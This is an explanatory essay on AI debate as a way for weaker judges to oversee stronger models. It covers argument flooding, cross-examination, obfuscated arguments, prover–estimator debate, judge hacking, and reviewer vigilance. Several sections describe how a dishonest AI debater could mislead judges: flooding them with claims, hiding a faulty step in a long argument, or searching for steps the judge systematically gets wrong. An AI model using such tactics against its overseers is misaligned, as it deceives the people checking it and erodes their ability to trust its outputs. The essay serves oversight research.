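In policy debate, a competitive format for American school and university teams, many debaters speak extremely fast to fit more arguments into a timed speech. They call this form of flooding "spreading", from "speed" and "reading". An eight-minute speech has room for 48 claims of 25 words at 150 words per minute, and 96 at 300 words per minute.

If both sides speak equally fast, the opponent can still answer the same share of claims. The judge is worse off, because 300 words per minute is well above the average reading rate of 238, and a listener cannot go back over a sentence. Speed may also persuade people directly. *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980) cites a 1976 experiment in which faster speech made a speaker seem more credible and persuaded listeners more. The researchers found no sign that speed had this effect by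 changing how well listeners understood the message or by stopping them from thinking of counter-arguments.

Policy debate also has a convention that favours flooding. Judges usually treat an argument that the other side fails to answer, called a "dropped" argument, as conceded. The convention keeps judges from deciding by their own opinions and forces the two sides to respond to each other. But judges who follow it count unanswered claims in favour of the debater who made them, as the fourth premise requires. A conceded argument doesn't necessarily win the debate, because the judge can still decide that it matters little.

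Some judges publish their preferences before a tournament and warn that they will not count arguments they could not follow. Leagues have introduced formats such as Public Forum, which is meant to be understandable to people without debate training. Liu and colleagues drew on Public Forum for the format of their debates, and in the final round they let debaters reinterpret the evidence but not add to it. This rule stops a debater from saving a flood of new evidence for the last turn, when it is too late for the opponent to reply.

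Spreading is popular, which suggests that it wins debates under these conventions. But its popularity doesn't show that it helps the side that is wrong, since policy motions rarely have a known correct answer and debaters have to argue both sides over a season.

Some AI experiments have used this convention. Prasad and Nguyen held 60 debates between ten language models on six policy motions, and their judging criteria included keeping track of dropped arguments. They did not vary the number of claims, so the debates can't show whether flooding worked, but the results do suggest another difficulty for the responding side. A debater that can answer only three of ten claims needs to know which ones are making it lose, and these models were poor at judging how they were doing. On average, they put their chance of winning at 73% before seeing the opponent's case and at 83% by the end. In 62% of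 the debates, both sides put their own chance at 75% or more.

### Do people count arguments or weigh them?

The best-known evidence on whether people count arguments comes from Petty and Cacioppo (1984), who asked students to read a case for introducing comprehensive examinations at their university. The most relevant comparison, described by Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014) in *"Top 10" reasons*, is between students who read three strong arguments, such as that the university would get the highest rating from an accrediting board, and students who read nine specious ones, such as that examining graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. Petty and Cacioppo also varied the stakes by leading some students to think the examinations might start the following year and others to think they were ten years away.

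The students who might have to take the examinations found the three strong arguments more persuasive than the nine specious ones, while the students with little at stake found the opposite. This suggests that flooding works on people who don't care much about the answer but backfires with people who do.

The experiment had no opponent, so nobody had refuted any of the nine arguments. Nine arguments also make a longer message than three, and readers may have responded to the length. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests that people may have learned from experience that strong cases tend to be long and detailed, and so use length as a shortcut when they are not reading carefully.

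Attempts to repeat the pattern have had mixed results. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes a similar experiment with three or nine arguments of moderate quality. To make some students more involved, the researchers let them vote on their final examination questions. The number of arguments had no significant effect, either on its own or in combination with involvement. Mentioning an examination may have made all the students more careful, leaving the experiment without a truly uninvolved group.

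Chaiken's experiment had nearly the opposite result to Petty and Cacioppo's. In it, 207 students read an interview in which a university administrator gave either two or six arguments for a position, such as sleeping much less than eight hours a night. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two. The number of arguments didn't affect the other students, who relied on how likeable the administrator seemed.

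The two results may be compatible. Chaiken's shorter messages used two arguments drawn at random from the same six, so the longer messages contained more arguments of similar quality, and careful readers had good reason to find them more convincing. Petty and Cacioppo's nine arguments were bad, and careful readers noticed. Careless readers relied on the speaker's likeability in Chaiken's experiment and on the number of arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's. A hurried judge might therefore be swayed by flooding in some debates and by something else, such as a confident tone, in others.

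Researchers have tested the broader theory on a larger scale, though not the effect of the number of arguments. A 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. FORRT's online record of replications includes an entry, *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, on a repeat with 2,365 participants. The repeat found that strong arguments were more convincing than weak ones, but did not find that the difference depended on how much people enjoy thinking. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (2017) reports that Luttrell, Petty and Xu later obtained the original pattern with a revised procedure. The theory may be right, but whether its predictions hold seems to depend on details of the experiment.

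Weaver and colleagues tested whether weaker arguments dilute stronger ones. They took real public campaigns that gave ten reasons for doing something and compared them with shortened versions that kept only the best two or three.

| Campaign and readers | Measure (1 to 7) | Best two or three reasons | All ten reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quitting smoking, 34 smokers | Inclination to quit | 5.36 | 3.90 |
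| Voting, 107 students | Likelihood of voting | 6.25 | 5.54 |
| Exercise, students who enjoy thinking | Likelihood of exercising | 4.99 | 3.66 |
| Exercise, students who enjoy thinking less | Likelihood of exercising | 4.21 | 4.62 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the last. These results are what one would expect if people average reasons instead of adding them. In the smoking study, a larger group that included more than just the smokers also rated the seriousness of each reason separately. The best two reasons averaged 6.6 and the other eight 5.8. If the smokers saw the reasons the same way and averaged them, the longer list should have seemed about 0.7 points less serious. Smokers who read the longer list rated smoking 1.6 points less serious and risky than those who read the shorter one, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of 0.7.

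These weaker reasons were true and relevant. Specious arguments might do more damage, because a reader who spots one may decide the speaker is unreliable and doubt the rest. Weaver and colleagues suggest this is why, in earlier studies, three strong arguments sometimes persuaded people more than the same three with three specious ones added. This resembles the rule that one falsehood discredits the whole speech, except that the reader has to find the falsehood without help, while a debate judge has an opponent to point it out.

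People who write persuasive messages don't seem to expect dilution. When Weaver and colleagues asked another 34 people which smoking campaign would work better, 88% chose the one with ten reasons. Debaters' use of flooding is therefore poor evidence that it works.

The experiments give some support to the idea that inattentive people simply add up arguments, but little support to the idea that attentive people do. Debate judges could behave like either group, since they usually have a stake in the answer through a bonus for being right, but a short deadline may force them to use the same shortcuts as people who don't care. None of these experiments compared readers who had more time with readers who had less.

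### How to test flooding by itself

The evidence so far does not isolate the effect of flooding. In the persuasion experiments, messages with more arguments were also longer, and nobody replied to them. Liu and colleagues found that verbosity had no significant effect by itself, but they also gave the wordier side an additional supporting reason. Parrish and colleagues found only a correlation between more snippets and more wins.

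A direct test would keep every turn at 250 words and vary the number of claims. It would need questions with known answers, such as questions about detective stories. In one version, a debater would make three claims and support them with the remaining words. In the other, the same debater would make ten claims without support. Both sets would be drawn at random from a pool of claims that other readers had rated as equally plausible. The opponent would refute three claims in each version, leaving none unanswered in the first and seven in the second.

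If the ten-claim version wins, the judge may have either liked the number of claims or disliked the supporting material. Another version with three bare claims and neutral filler would help separate these two explanations. To test whether one falsehood can discredit a speech, the researchers could add a sentence to the opponent's reply saying that the three refuted claims are a reason to distrust the other seven.

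The honest debater would flood in half of the debates and the dishonest debater in the other half, to show whether flooding helps one of them more. Each judge would also get a random deadline of 5 or 15 minutes. With two turns per side, the transcript is 1,000 words long and takes an average reader just over four minutes, so judges with 5 minutes could barely finish reading, while those with 15 would have time to check claims.

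Such an experiment would have to be large. Detecting a rise in the flooding side's win rate from 50% to 60%, with the usual 80% power, takes about 385 independent judgements for each version. Testing whether flooding helps the dishonest side 10 percentage points more than the honest side takes about 770 in each of four groups, or roughly 3,100 in total, and comparing deadlines as well would take more. Liu and colleagues had 369 participants, who judged one debate each. AI judges would be far cheaper, since Prasad and Nguyen spent $13 running their models, but an AI judge's response to ten claims may not predict a tired person's.

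## How few checks a judge needs, and when checking fails

The judges in the previous sections tried to read the whole transcript, but they may not need to, because the debaters can read it and point to the one passage that matters. Padding and flooding would then take up none of the judge's time, however long the transcript became. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that this works even for very large calculations, if the debaters can find any error and the judge can check any step. Real debaters and judges often don't meet these conditions.

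### Cross-examination

Suppose Alice claims that 1,000 invoices add up to $482,650, and Bob claims that they don't. In a cross-examination, one debater writes out all the steps and the other points to one alleged error for the judge to check:

1. Alice writes down the running total after each invoice, which takes 1,000 lines.
2. Bob goes through the lines and either accepts them all or names one that he says is wrong. Here he names line 612.
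3. The judge reads the total on line 611 ($291,310), the amount of invoice 612 ($85) and the total on line 612 ($291,495).
4. The judge adds the first two numbers and gets $291,395. Line 612 is wrong, so Alice loses. If it had been right, Bob would have lost.

If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her lines must be wrong, and an honest Bob can name it. If Alice is honest, all her lines are correct, so any line a dishonest Bob names will pass the judge's check. Either way, the honest side can win, and the judge has to do only one addition.

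Without Bob's help, a judge who checks ten lines at random has a 1% chance of finding a single wrong line. If Alice pads her calculation with 500 unnecessary lines, Bob has more to read, but the judge still checks only one line. Flooding the debate with claims doesn't help Alice either, because she loses if Bob shows that one step is false, and he doesn't have to answer the rest.

The prime-counting example from the 2018 paper also ended with a single check, but the debaters needed about twenty rounds to narrow their disagreement. In cross-examination, Bob goes straight to the faulty step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took the technique from earlier work, including a 2020 write-up by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano.

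### Counting the bits a judge must read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the judge's work by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge has to read, from the question and the transcript together, in a debate that the honest side can always win. The length of the transcript doesn't count toward this measure.

Suppose a calculation is written as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each take two bits and produce one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both inputs are 1. Alice claims that the circuit's final output is 0, and Bob claims that it is 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob sends the number of one gate. If the circuit has *m* gates, Bob's number takes log₂(*m*) bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of gates he can tell apart.

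The judge knows how the circuit is wired, and so knows what kind of gate Bob has picked and where its inputs come from. Three more bits are enough to check it: the output that Alice wrote for the gate and the values of its two inputs. If the output doesn't follow from the inputs, Bob wins. He also wins if he points to the final gate and Alice herself has written 1 there. Otherwise Alice wins. The judge has read

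log₂(*m*) + 3

bits in total. For a calculation with a million steps, this is about 20 bits for Bob's pointer and 3 for the check.

| Steps in the calculation | Bits for the pointer | Total bits read | Time to read every step, at 10 words per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 13 | 42 minutes |
| 1 million | 20 | 23 | 700 hours |
| 1 billion | 30 | 33 | 80 years |

The reading times are based on Brysbaert's average of 238 words per minute. A calculation a thousand times longer takes a thousand times as long to read but adds only ten bits to the judge's work.

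Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a method closer to the prime-counting debate, in which the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow back. The judge reads one bit per level of the circuit, plus one more. This is efficient if the circuit is shallow, but if the million gates are arranged in 1,000 levels, the judge reads up to 1,001 bits, compared with 23 in a cross-examination.

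No method can do much better than cross-examination on questions whose answer may depend on any part of a long input. A judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, looks first at one place, then at one of two places, then at one of four, and so on. That makes fewer than 2^*ℓ* places across all possible debates. If the input has more bits than this, there are some the judge never reads in any debate, even when one of them decides the answer. A million-bit input therefore requires the judge to read at least about 20 bits. Letting the judge choose places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

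The main theorem is that judges who read a number of bits proportional to log(*n*), where *n* is the length of the question, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. PSPACE is the class of problems from the 2018 paper's theorem, and "/poly" means the judge may also use a reference sheet of moderate size that is fixed for each question length. So if a debate can settle a question for a judge who reads all of a reasonably long transcript, another debate can settle it for a judge who reads almost none of its transcript.

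The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's reasoning. Alice and Bob first hold an ordinary debate. Alice then writes out, step by step, how the judge would reach a verdict from the transcript, and Bob points to one step he claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The converse holds because a judge who reads so few bits can reach only a limited number of places in the transcript, so the debaters can leave out the rest and the reference sheet can list what the judge does in every case.

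Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is a little optimistic, because "proportional to log(*n*)" can omit a multiplier. If the judge's reasoning takes *n*² steps, the formula gives 43 bits for the same question.

Bits are also a poor measure of a person's effort. In a debate held in English, the judge would have to read Bob's pointer, the disputed step and whatever the step relies on. If these come to 100 words, an average reader needs 25 seconds, or 46 seconds at the 130 words per minute from the error-spotting test. Both are far less than the 13 minutes an average reader needs for a 3,000-word transcript.

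The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability, that the judge never misjudges a step, and that each step can be checked in isolation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case of debaters with limited computing power as an open problem. They also leave open whether debates between real language models would save the judge this much reading.

### When nobody can find the faulty step

A cross-examination fails if the honest debater knows that the other side's conclusion is wrong but can't say where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in 2020, in debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters could build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a hard-to-find mistake somewhere in it. The honest debaters were confident that the conclusion was false but couldn't find the mistake, and the dishonest debaters often didn't know where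 it was either.

Such an argument can arise without any single step looking weak. Suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps and its conclusion holds only if every step is right. Bob examines each step and thinks it is 99% likely to be correct. If mistakes are independent, the whole argument has about a 37% chance of being correct, so Bob has good reason to doubt it. But if exactly one step is wrong and he has to guess which, he has a 1% chance of picking the right one.

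Factoring large numbers shows that even very capable debaters can be in this position. Quick tests can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing its factors, and finding the factors may be beyond any existing computer. Alice can claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into a million ranges, and claim for each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. The example is somewhat artificial because Bob could explain the quick test to the judge, but on many questions he will have no such shortcut.

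More reading time doesn't help the judge against an obfuscated argument. The judge could study all million claims for a year and still know no more than Bob. By contrast, when Bob flooded the holiday debate, Alice knew what was wrong with each of his claims and only lacked the space to explain it, so longer turns or more rounds would have helped her. Even unlimited space wouldn't help the honest debater against an obfuscated argument, because she can't tell which claim is wrong.

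Changing the rules for the verdict doesn't solve the problem. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found an error, a dishonest debater can win by making the argument long and intricate. If the judge instead rejects an argument whenever the opponent insists it must be wrong somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat any long, correct argument. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a related tactic, in which a losing debater deliberately complicates the debate to make the result less predictable.

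It is unclear how often obfuscated arguments would arise between AI debaters. According to Irving, who co-wrote both the 2018 and the 2026 paper, most later experiments were too small or too weak in other ways to detect the problem. He has also said that Barnes's experiments held to a higher standard of success than some of the follow-ups. Recent results don't settle the question. Carro and colleagues point out that their questions were hard because the subjects were unfamiliar, not because they required many steps of reasoning. Their debates therefore had little room for a hidden faulty step.

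Honest debaters also lose because they argue poorly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. Most of the wrong verdicts in debates were due to mistakes by the honest debater, especially poorly chosen quotations. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence in the story. These failures are less worrying than obfuscated arguments, because the decisive evidence existed and a better debater could have found it.

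A debater that points out errors is useful only if it finds them more reliably than the judge does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Carro et al., 2026) found in experiments that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which the honest debater doesn't have to locate the error. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it disputes and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a judge to decide.

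When Alice is the prover and her argument has 100 steps, Bob can give every step a probability of 99%. These estimates imply that her conclusion has only a 37% chance of being right, so Bob can decline to accept it without calling any step false. Alice, the dishonest debater, now has the burden of finding the mistake, instead of Bob, the honest one. To defend her conclusion, she has to show that Bob's estimates are badly wrong somewhere. She can't, because 99% is a reasonable estimate for every step and she doesn't know where the mistake is either.

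But Bob can treat a correct argument the same way. If all 100 steps are true, Alice can prove any one of them and show that Bob's estimate was one percentage point too low, but that doesn't establish a conclusion that depends on all of them. Honest provers can therefore count on winning only if their argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the steps make little difference to the conclusion.

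Alice's argument is unstable because lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion from 100% to 37%. If a conclusion instead rests on 15 independent pieces of evidence, each 80% reliable, and Alice goes with the majority, she will be right 99.6% of the time. If each piece is only 79% reliable, she will still be right 99.4% of the time.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The proof doesn't show that the arguments people care about are stable. UK AISI lists this gap as an open problem and asks whether researchers can make unstable arguments stable, much as error-correcting codes make unreliable computers reliable. It also notes that the estimator still needs more computing power than the prover.

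One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote, but the judge can't verify that the pieces are independent. If 15 independent pieces are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 99.6% of the time, but this falls to 80% if all 15 come from the same outdated guidebook. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an online post, goes further and claims that a prover can supply correlated evidence that no check available to the judge could distinguish from independent evidence. Its author doesn't work on debate protocols and says that no specialist has checked the argument. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras identify the independence problem themselves, so the underlying weakness is not in doubt.

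The debaters also have to be similar. Irving expects that a prover can't hide much from an estimator that is the same or nearly the same model and can see the prover's reasoning or the material it works from. A stronger or very different prover may find arguments that it can work through but the estimator can't. The prover must also have the correct answers to the smaller claims, which rules out questions that neither system understands. Even if all these conditions hold, the theorem describes the debaters' best strategies, and training might not produce them.

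### When the judge is wrong about the step

Finding the faulty step doesn't help if the judge then misjudges it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker AI models in place of human judges. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, and it could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters. One possible reason is that a weak judge may fail to recognise a flaw even after the honest debater has pointed it out.

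Human judges can also miss what a debater shows them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that misreading the debate or overlooking key evidence accounted for a larger share of judges' mistakes in debates than in consultancies. Judges may also lack the knowledge to check a step. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports mostly negative results from an experiment in which AI systems debated computer code in front of judges with no coding experience.

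How much these errors matter depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose the judge is right about 99% of steps. If the errors are random, an honest debater loses a cross-examination about 1% of the time, and a majority of three independent judges would reduce this to 0.03%. If the errors are systematic, the judge misjudges the same steps every time. If Alice is honest and writes out a million correct steps, the judge would call about 10,000 of them mistakes. If Bob is dishonest and knows just one of those steps, he can win every time by pointing to it. Cross-examination saves the judge from reading the whole transcript by letting a debater choose where the judge looks, but this also lets a dishonest debater choose a step that the judge will get wrong.

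A dishonest Alice can also search for a false argument whose only faulty step is one the judge will accept. If each false argument she considers has an independent 1% chance of being like this, she has a 10% chance of finding one among ten arguments, 63% among a hundred and over 99% among five hundred. The judge's average accuracy of 99% therefore gives little protection against a debater who can search through many arguments.

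This is judge hacking, and it is a particular danger in recursive debate, where the debaters keep breaking a claim into smaller ones and the judge rules only on the last. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026) argues that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win, although diverse juries may reduce the risk. The judge also has to be reliable on the worst claims a debater could steer towards, not only on average. Most debate experiments measure average reliability, which is easier to achieve. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed, assigned statements, so a debater free to search for weak spots might lower the 57.6% average accuracy of their human judges.

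*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* raised this danger early, comparing exploiting a human judge to exploiting a bug in a program. It left open how well debate works when a judge departs from the ideal. Debate may work poorly in that case under a protocol like cross-examination, because the verdict depends on a single judgement. A judge who reads the whole debate might get one step wrong and still choose the correct answer based on the rest.

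A further round of argument can help a weak judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), an AI judge's verdicts served as the training reward. When the judge was deliberately weakened, letting the first debater reply to the critic nearly restored the accuracy that a standard judge reached without the reply. The judge's ability to tell right from wrong answers still declined during training, at a similar rate and from a lower starting point.

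Irving doubts that a better protocol could remove systematic human error altogether. He describes debate as a shortcut through a reasoning process that relies on human judgements and is too large to run in full. If people are systematically biased, the full process may already give wrong answers, and a perfect shortcut would reproduce them. His example is AI safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new safety scheme will work. He thinks some protocols could withstand certain kinds of bias, and *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* looks for such partial remedies. Buhl and colleagues likewise treat good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements of their safety case, so prover–estimator debate would meet only the second.

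### Steps that depend on one another

A judge can check an addition without reading the rest of the calculation, but often can't check a step in an ordinary argument without reading the other steps. Suppose Bob argues for Bali in two steps. He says first that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and then that a passport that takes two weeks will arrive before the flight. In the first step, "two weeks" is the time the office needs to process an application. In the second, it also includes delivery. A judge who checks either step alone will find nothing wrong with it, but the conclusion is false.

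Alice could expose the trick if the rules let her point to two steps at once. Identifying any pair among a million steps takes only 39 bits, so the pointer adds little reading. But the judge has to understand both steps and notice that a phrase has changed meaning, which is harder than checking an addition. If a step relies on 20 earlier statements of 25 words each, the judge has to read 500 words, which takes about two minutes. The more context a step needs, the closer the judge comes to reading the whole transcript.

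Other steps have no agreed answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Experts may disagree about this even with plenty of time, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Breaking a question into smaller ones helps only if the smaller ones are easier to judge.

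The PSPACE/poly theorem also requires Alice to write out the judge's reasoning step by step, which she can do if the judge follows a known procedure. A person who weighs two arguments and finds one more plausible has no such procedure to write out, and neither does a large language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that handling judges whose workings the debaters can't use in this way is another open problem.

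### When a few checks did harm

The rules of cross-examination determine which step the judge checks and what the result means. Without those rules, a few checks can make a judge less accurate, as happened in a small experiment with AI judges. The experimenter used an AI model to write descriptions of three fictional continents, including their politics and history, and 106 questions about them, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open language model, had the full description and debated each question for three rounds.

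The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw the transcript but not the description. Before deciding, it could ask another copy of the 70B model whether the description supported a particular assertion. This fact-checker answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The experimenter produced three debates per question and had judges decide all 318 debates with zero, one, two or five checks.

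| Questions the judge could ask | Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge | Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates) | 0.0% | not tested |

With the 70B judge, a single question raised the dishonest side's wins from about 6 debates to 28. That increase is nearly four standard errors if the debates are treated as independent, although three debates about the same question are not entirely independent. The evidence for the 8B judge is weaker, because only the increase with two questions is more than two standard errors above zero. The apparent recovery to a perfect score with 20 questions could be chance, since a judge with a true error rate of 5.3% would have a 12% chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates.

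The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without asking questions but got wrong when they asked them. In about 60% of these cases with the 70B judge, the fact-checker had wrongly undermined a statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether an organisation had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description said that it had paid but didn't mention a dispute. The fact-checker answered "no" when it should have answered "not addressed". The fact-checker was largely at fault, but the judge made the problem worse by letting one unimportant detail outweigh the rest of the honest debater's case.

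In about 80% of the cases with the 8B judge, the judge had asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater. The fact-checker confirmed it, and the judge concluded that the dishonest debater had the better argument. A judge in the holiday debate would make the same mistake if it confirmed that Bali has good surfing and then trusted Bob about the passport.

Both failures come from giving one answer too much weight. Suppose 85% of an honest debater's statements would pass a fact-check and 75% of a dishonest debater's would, because most of what a dishonest debater says is true. If an undecided judge checks one random statement from a debater and it passes, the chance that the debater is honest should rise only from 50% to 53%. If it fails, the chance should fall to about 38%. A judge who treats either result as decisive will often be wrong. Many checks would begin to reveal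 the difference between the two debaters, which may be why the error rate was lower with five questions than with two.

The experiment doesn't show that the extra errors systematically favor the dishonest side. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time without questions, so almost any disturbance, even a random one, would have given the dishonest side more wins. The 8B judge's errors look easier to exploit, because a debater can deliberately add true but irrelevant statements. The debaters in this experiment had no instructions to do this and didn't learn from the verdicts.

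We also don't know whether people would react to a few fact-checks in the same way. They do have trouble telling when they have seen enough. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges could decide when to end the debate, and a central reason for their mistakes was ending it too early, sometimes after a single round.

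## Attention over a long session

The experiments so far looked at how people judge a single case, but someone who judges debates or reviews AI output for a living will decide many in a row. People use the word "fatigue" for at least four things that might then go wrong:

- In the vigilance decrement, people watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time goes on.
- In the low-prevalence effect, people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they have only just started.
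- With tiredness from time on task, hours of mental work make people slower and less accurate.
- In decision fatigue, people who have made many decisions supposedly fall back on the easiest or default choice.

The evidence is strong for the first two and weak for the last. A reviewer who becomes less willing to object can also miss more flaws while being no worse at recognising them, so it helps to measure skill and willingness to object separately.

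### Signal detection theory

A reviewer may accept a flawed output because it looks like a sound one, or because it looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to reject. Signal detection theory separates these two reasons. It assumes that every output arouses some suspicion, and that the amount varies around a higher average for flawed outputs than for sound ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime") and measures the reviewer's skill. The criterion, *c*, is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects an output, measured from the midpoint between the averages.

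Accepting a flawed output is a miss, and rejecting a sound one is a false alarm. (AI researchers often call the miss rate the false positive rate, because the reviewer has wrongly passed the output as correct.) If suspicion follows a normal distribution, the two error rates are

misses = Φ(*c* − d′/2) and false alarms = Φ(−*c* − d′/2).

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are flawed. Only the criterion changes between the rows of this table:

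| Criterion | Flawed outputs accepted | Sound outputs rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% (3 of 20) | 16% (155 of 980) | 84% |
| 0.5 | 31% (6 of 20) | 7% (65 of 980) | 93% |
| 1 | 50% (10 of 20) | 2% (22 of 980) | 97% |

Misses triple even though the reviewer's skill has not changed. Overall accuracy rises at the same time, so anyone tracking only accuracy would think the reviewer had improved.

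A reviewer who earns a bonus for each correct verdict has good reason to raise the criterion. If a share *p* of the outputs is flawed, accuracy is highest at *c* = ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/d′. In this example, *c* is then 1.9, and the reviewer accepts 83% of the flawed outputs but is right 98.2% of the time, compared with 98% for accepting everything unread. The best criterion returns to zero only if the reviewer loses 49 times as much for missing a flaw as for a false alarm.

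### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more and more German submarines as their watch went on, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In the test he published in 1948, participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second and occasionally skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, about 1% of its movements. *Vigilance and Target Detection* (National Academies Press) reports that detection of the skips fell by about 10% after half an hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* reports that a half-hour break restored detection completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also improved it sharply.

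Later researchers have repeatedly found the decline, but they disagree about whether people become less able to tell signals from noise (a lower d′) or less willing to report a signal (a stricter criterion). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this argument. Most early studies that used signal detection theory found a stricter criterion and no fall in d′. But a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues found that d′ fell over a session by an average of 0.71 standard deviations across 138 experimental conditions.

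Thomson and colleagues replied that much of this fall could be an artefact of having too few false alarms. Suppose someone's criterion rises during a session while d′ stays at 3.7. Hits drop from 90% to 69%, and false alarms from 0.7% to 0.06%. If each block has 100 non-signals, this person will probably make at most one false alarm in the first block and almost certainly none in the last. The researcher sees hits fall while false alarms barely change, which looks like a loss of skill.

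To get around this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a series of words for the names of four-legged animals and added lures, the names of animals without four legs. In the responses to targets and lures alone, the criterion became stricter but d′ did not fall. Other researchers have criticised their argument, and Klein and Feltmate think it goes too far in rejecting a loss of skill in every task. Some of the decline also comes from lapses, when people stop attending for a while and report nothing. A reanalysis of one large study attributed an apparent loss of skill to lapses.

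Why performance declines is also unsettled. Overload theories hold that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource, so performance should decline faster when the task is more demanding. Some experiments have found this. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes several in which people who had to hold more in working memory lost more accuracy over time. Underload theories hold that watching is so dull that people's minds wander. *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* cites a supporting study in which people who reported more mindlessness did worse when targets were infrequent.

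The effect of feedback is hard to explain with overload theories. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that telling people at intervals how they are doing reduces the decline in vigilance. Feedback seems unlikely to refill a used-up resource, since people with and without feedback had the same opportunities to rest. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause of the decline as a central question for the field.

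Under the overload theory, long and intricate transcripts will tire the judge, and a dishonest debater could make this worse by padding. The underload theory predicts instead that the judge is most at risk after a long run of easy cases in which nothing was wrong, whatever the debaters write.

It is doubtful that judges of written debates suffer a vigilance decrement. A faulty argument stays on the page, whereas Mackworth's signal lasted a moment and anyone who looked away missed it for good. Broadbent, one of the founders of this research, concluded in 1971 that there was no decrement for signals that remain in view. In the 1995 meta-analysis, the tasks most like judging had infrequent events, used symbols such as digits instead of lights or tones, and made people compare each item with something in memory. The average fall in d′ on these tasks was 0.78 standard deviations, but only 3 of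 the 138 conditions were of this kind, which is far too few to rely on.

Performance doesn't consistently decline more over a session when the task is more complex. In one experiment, people who watched three displays at once got worse from the first signal. In others, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed some signals throughout. A judge reading a complicated debate could follow either pattern.

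### When flaws are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants searched cluttered images for tools among other objects, roughly as an airport screener searches luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

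Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people and also recorded false alarms. The table shows results for the ten who could not change their answers. The last two columns are calculated from the group's average error rates.

| Images with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
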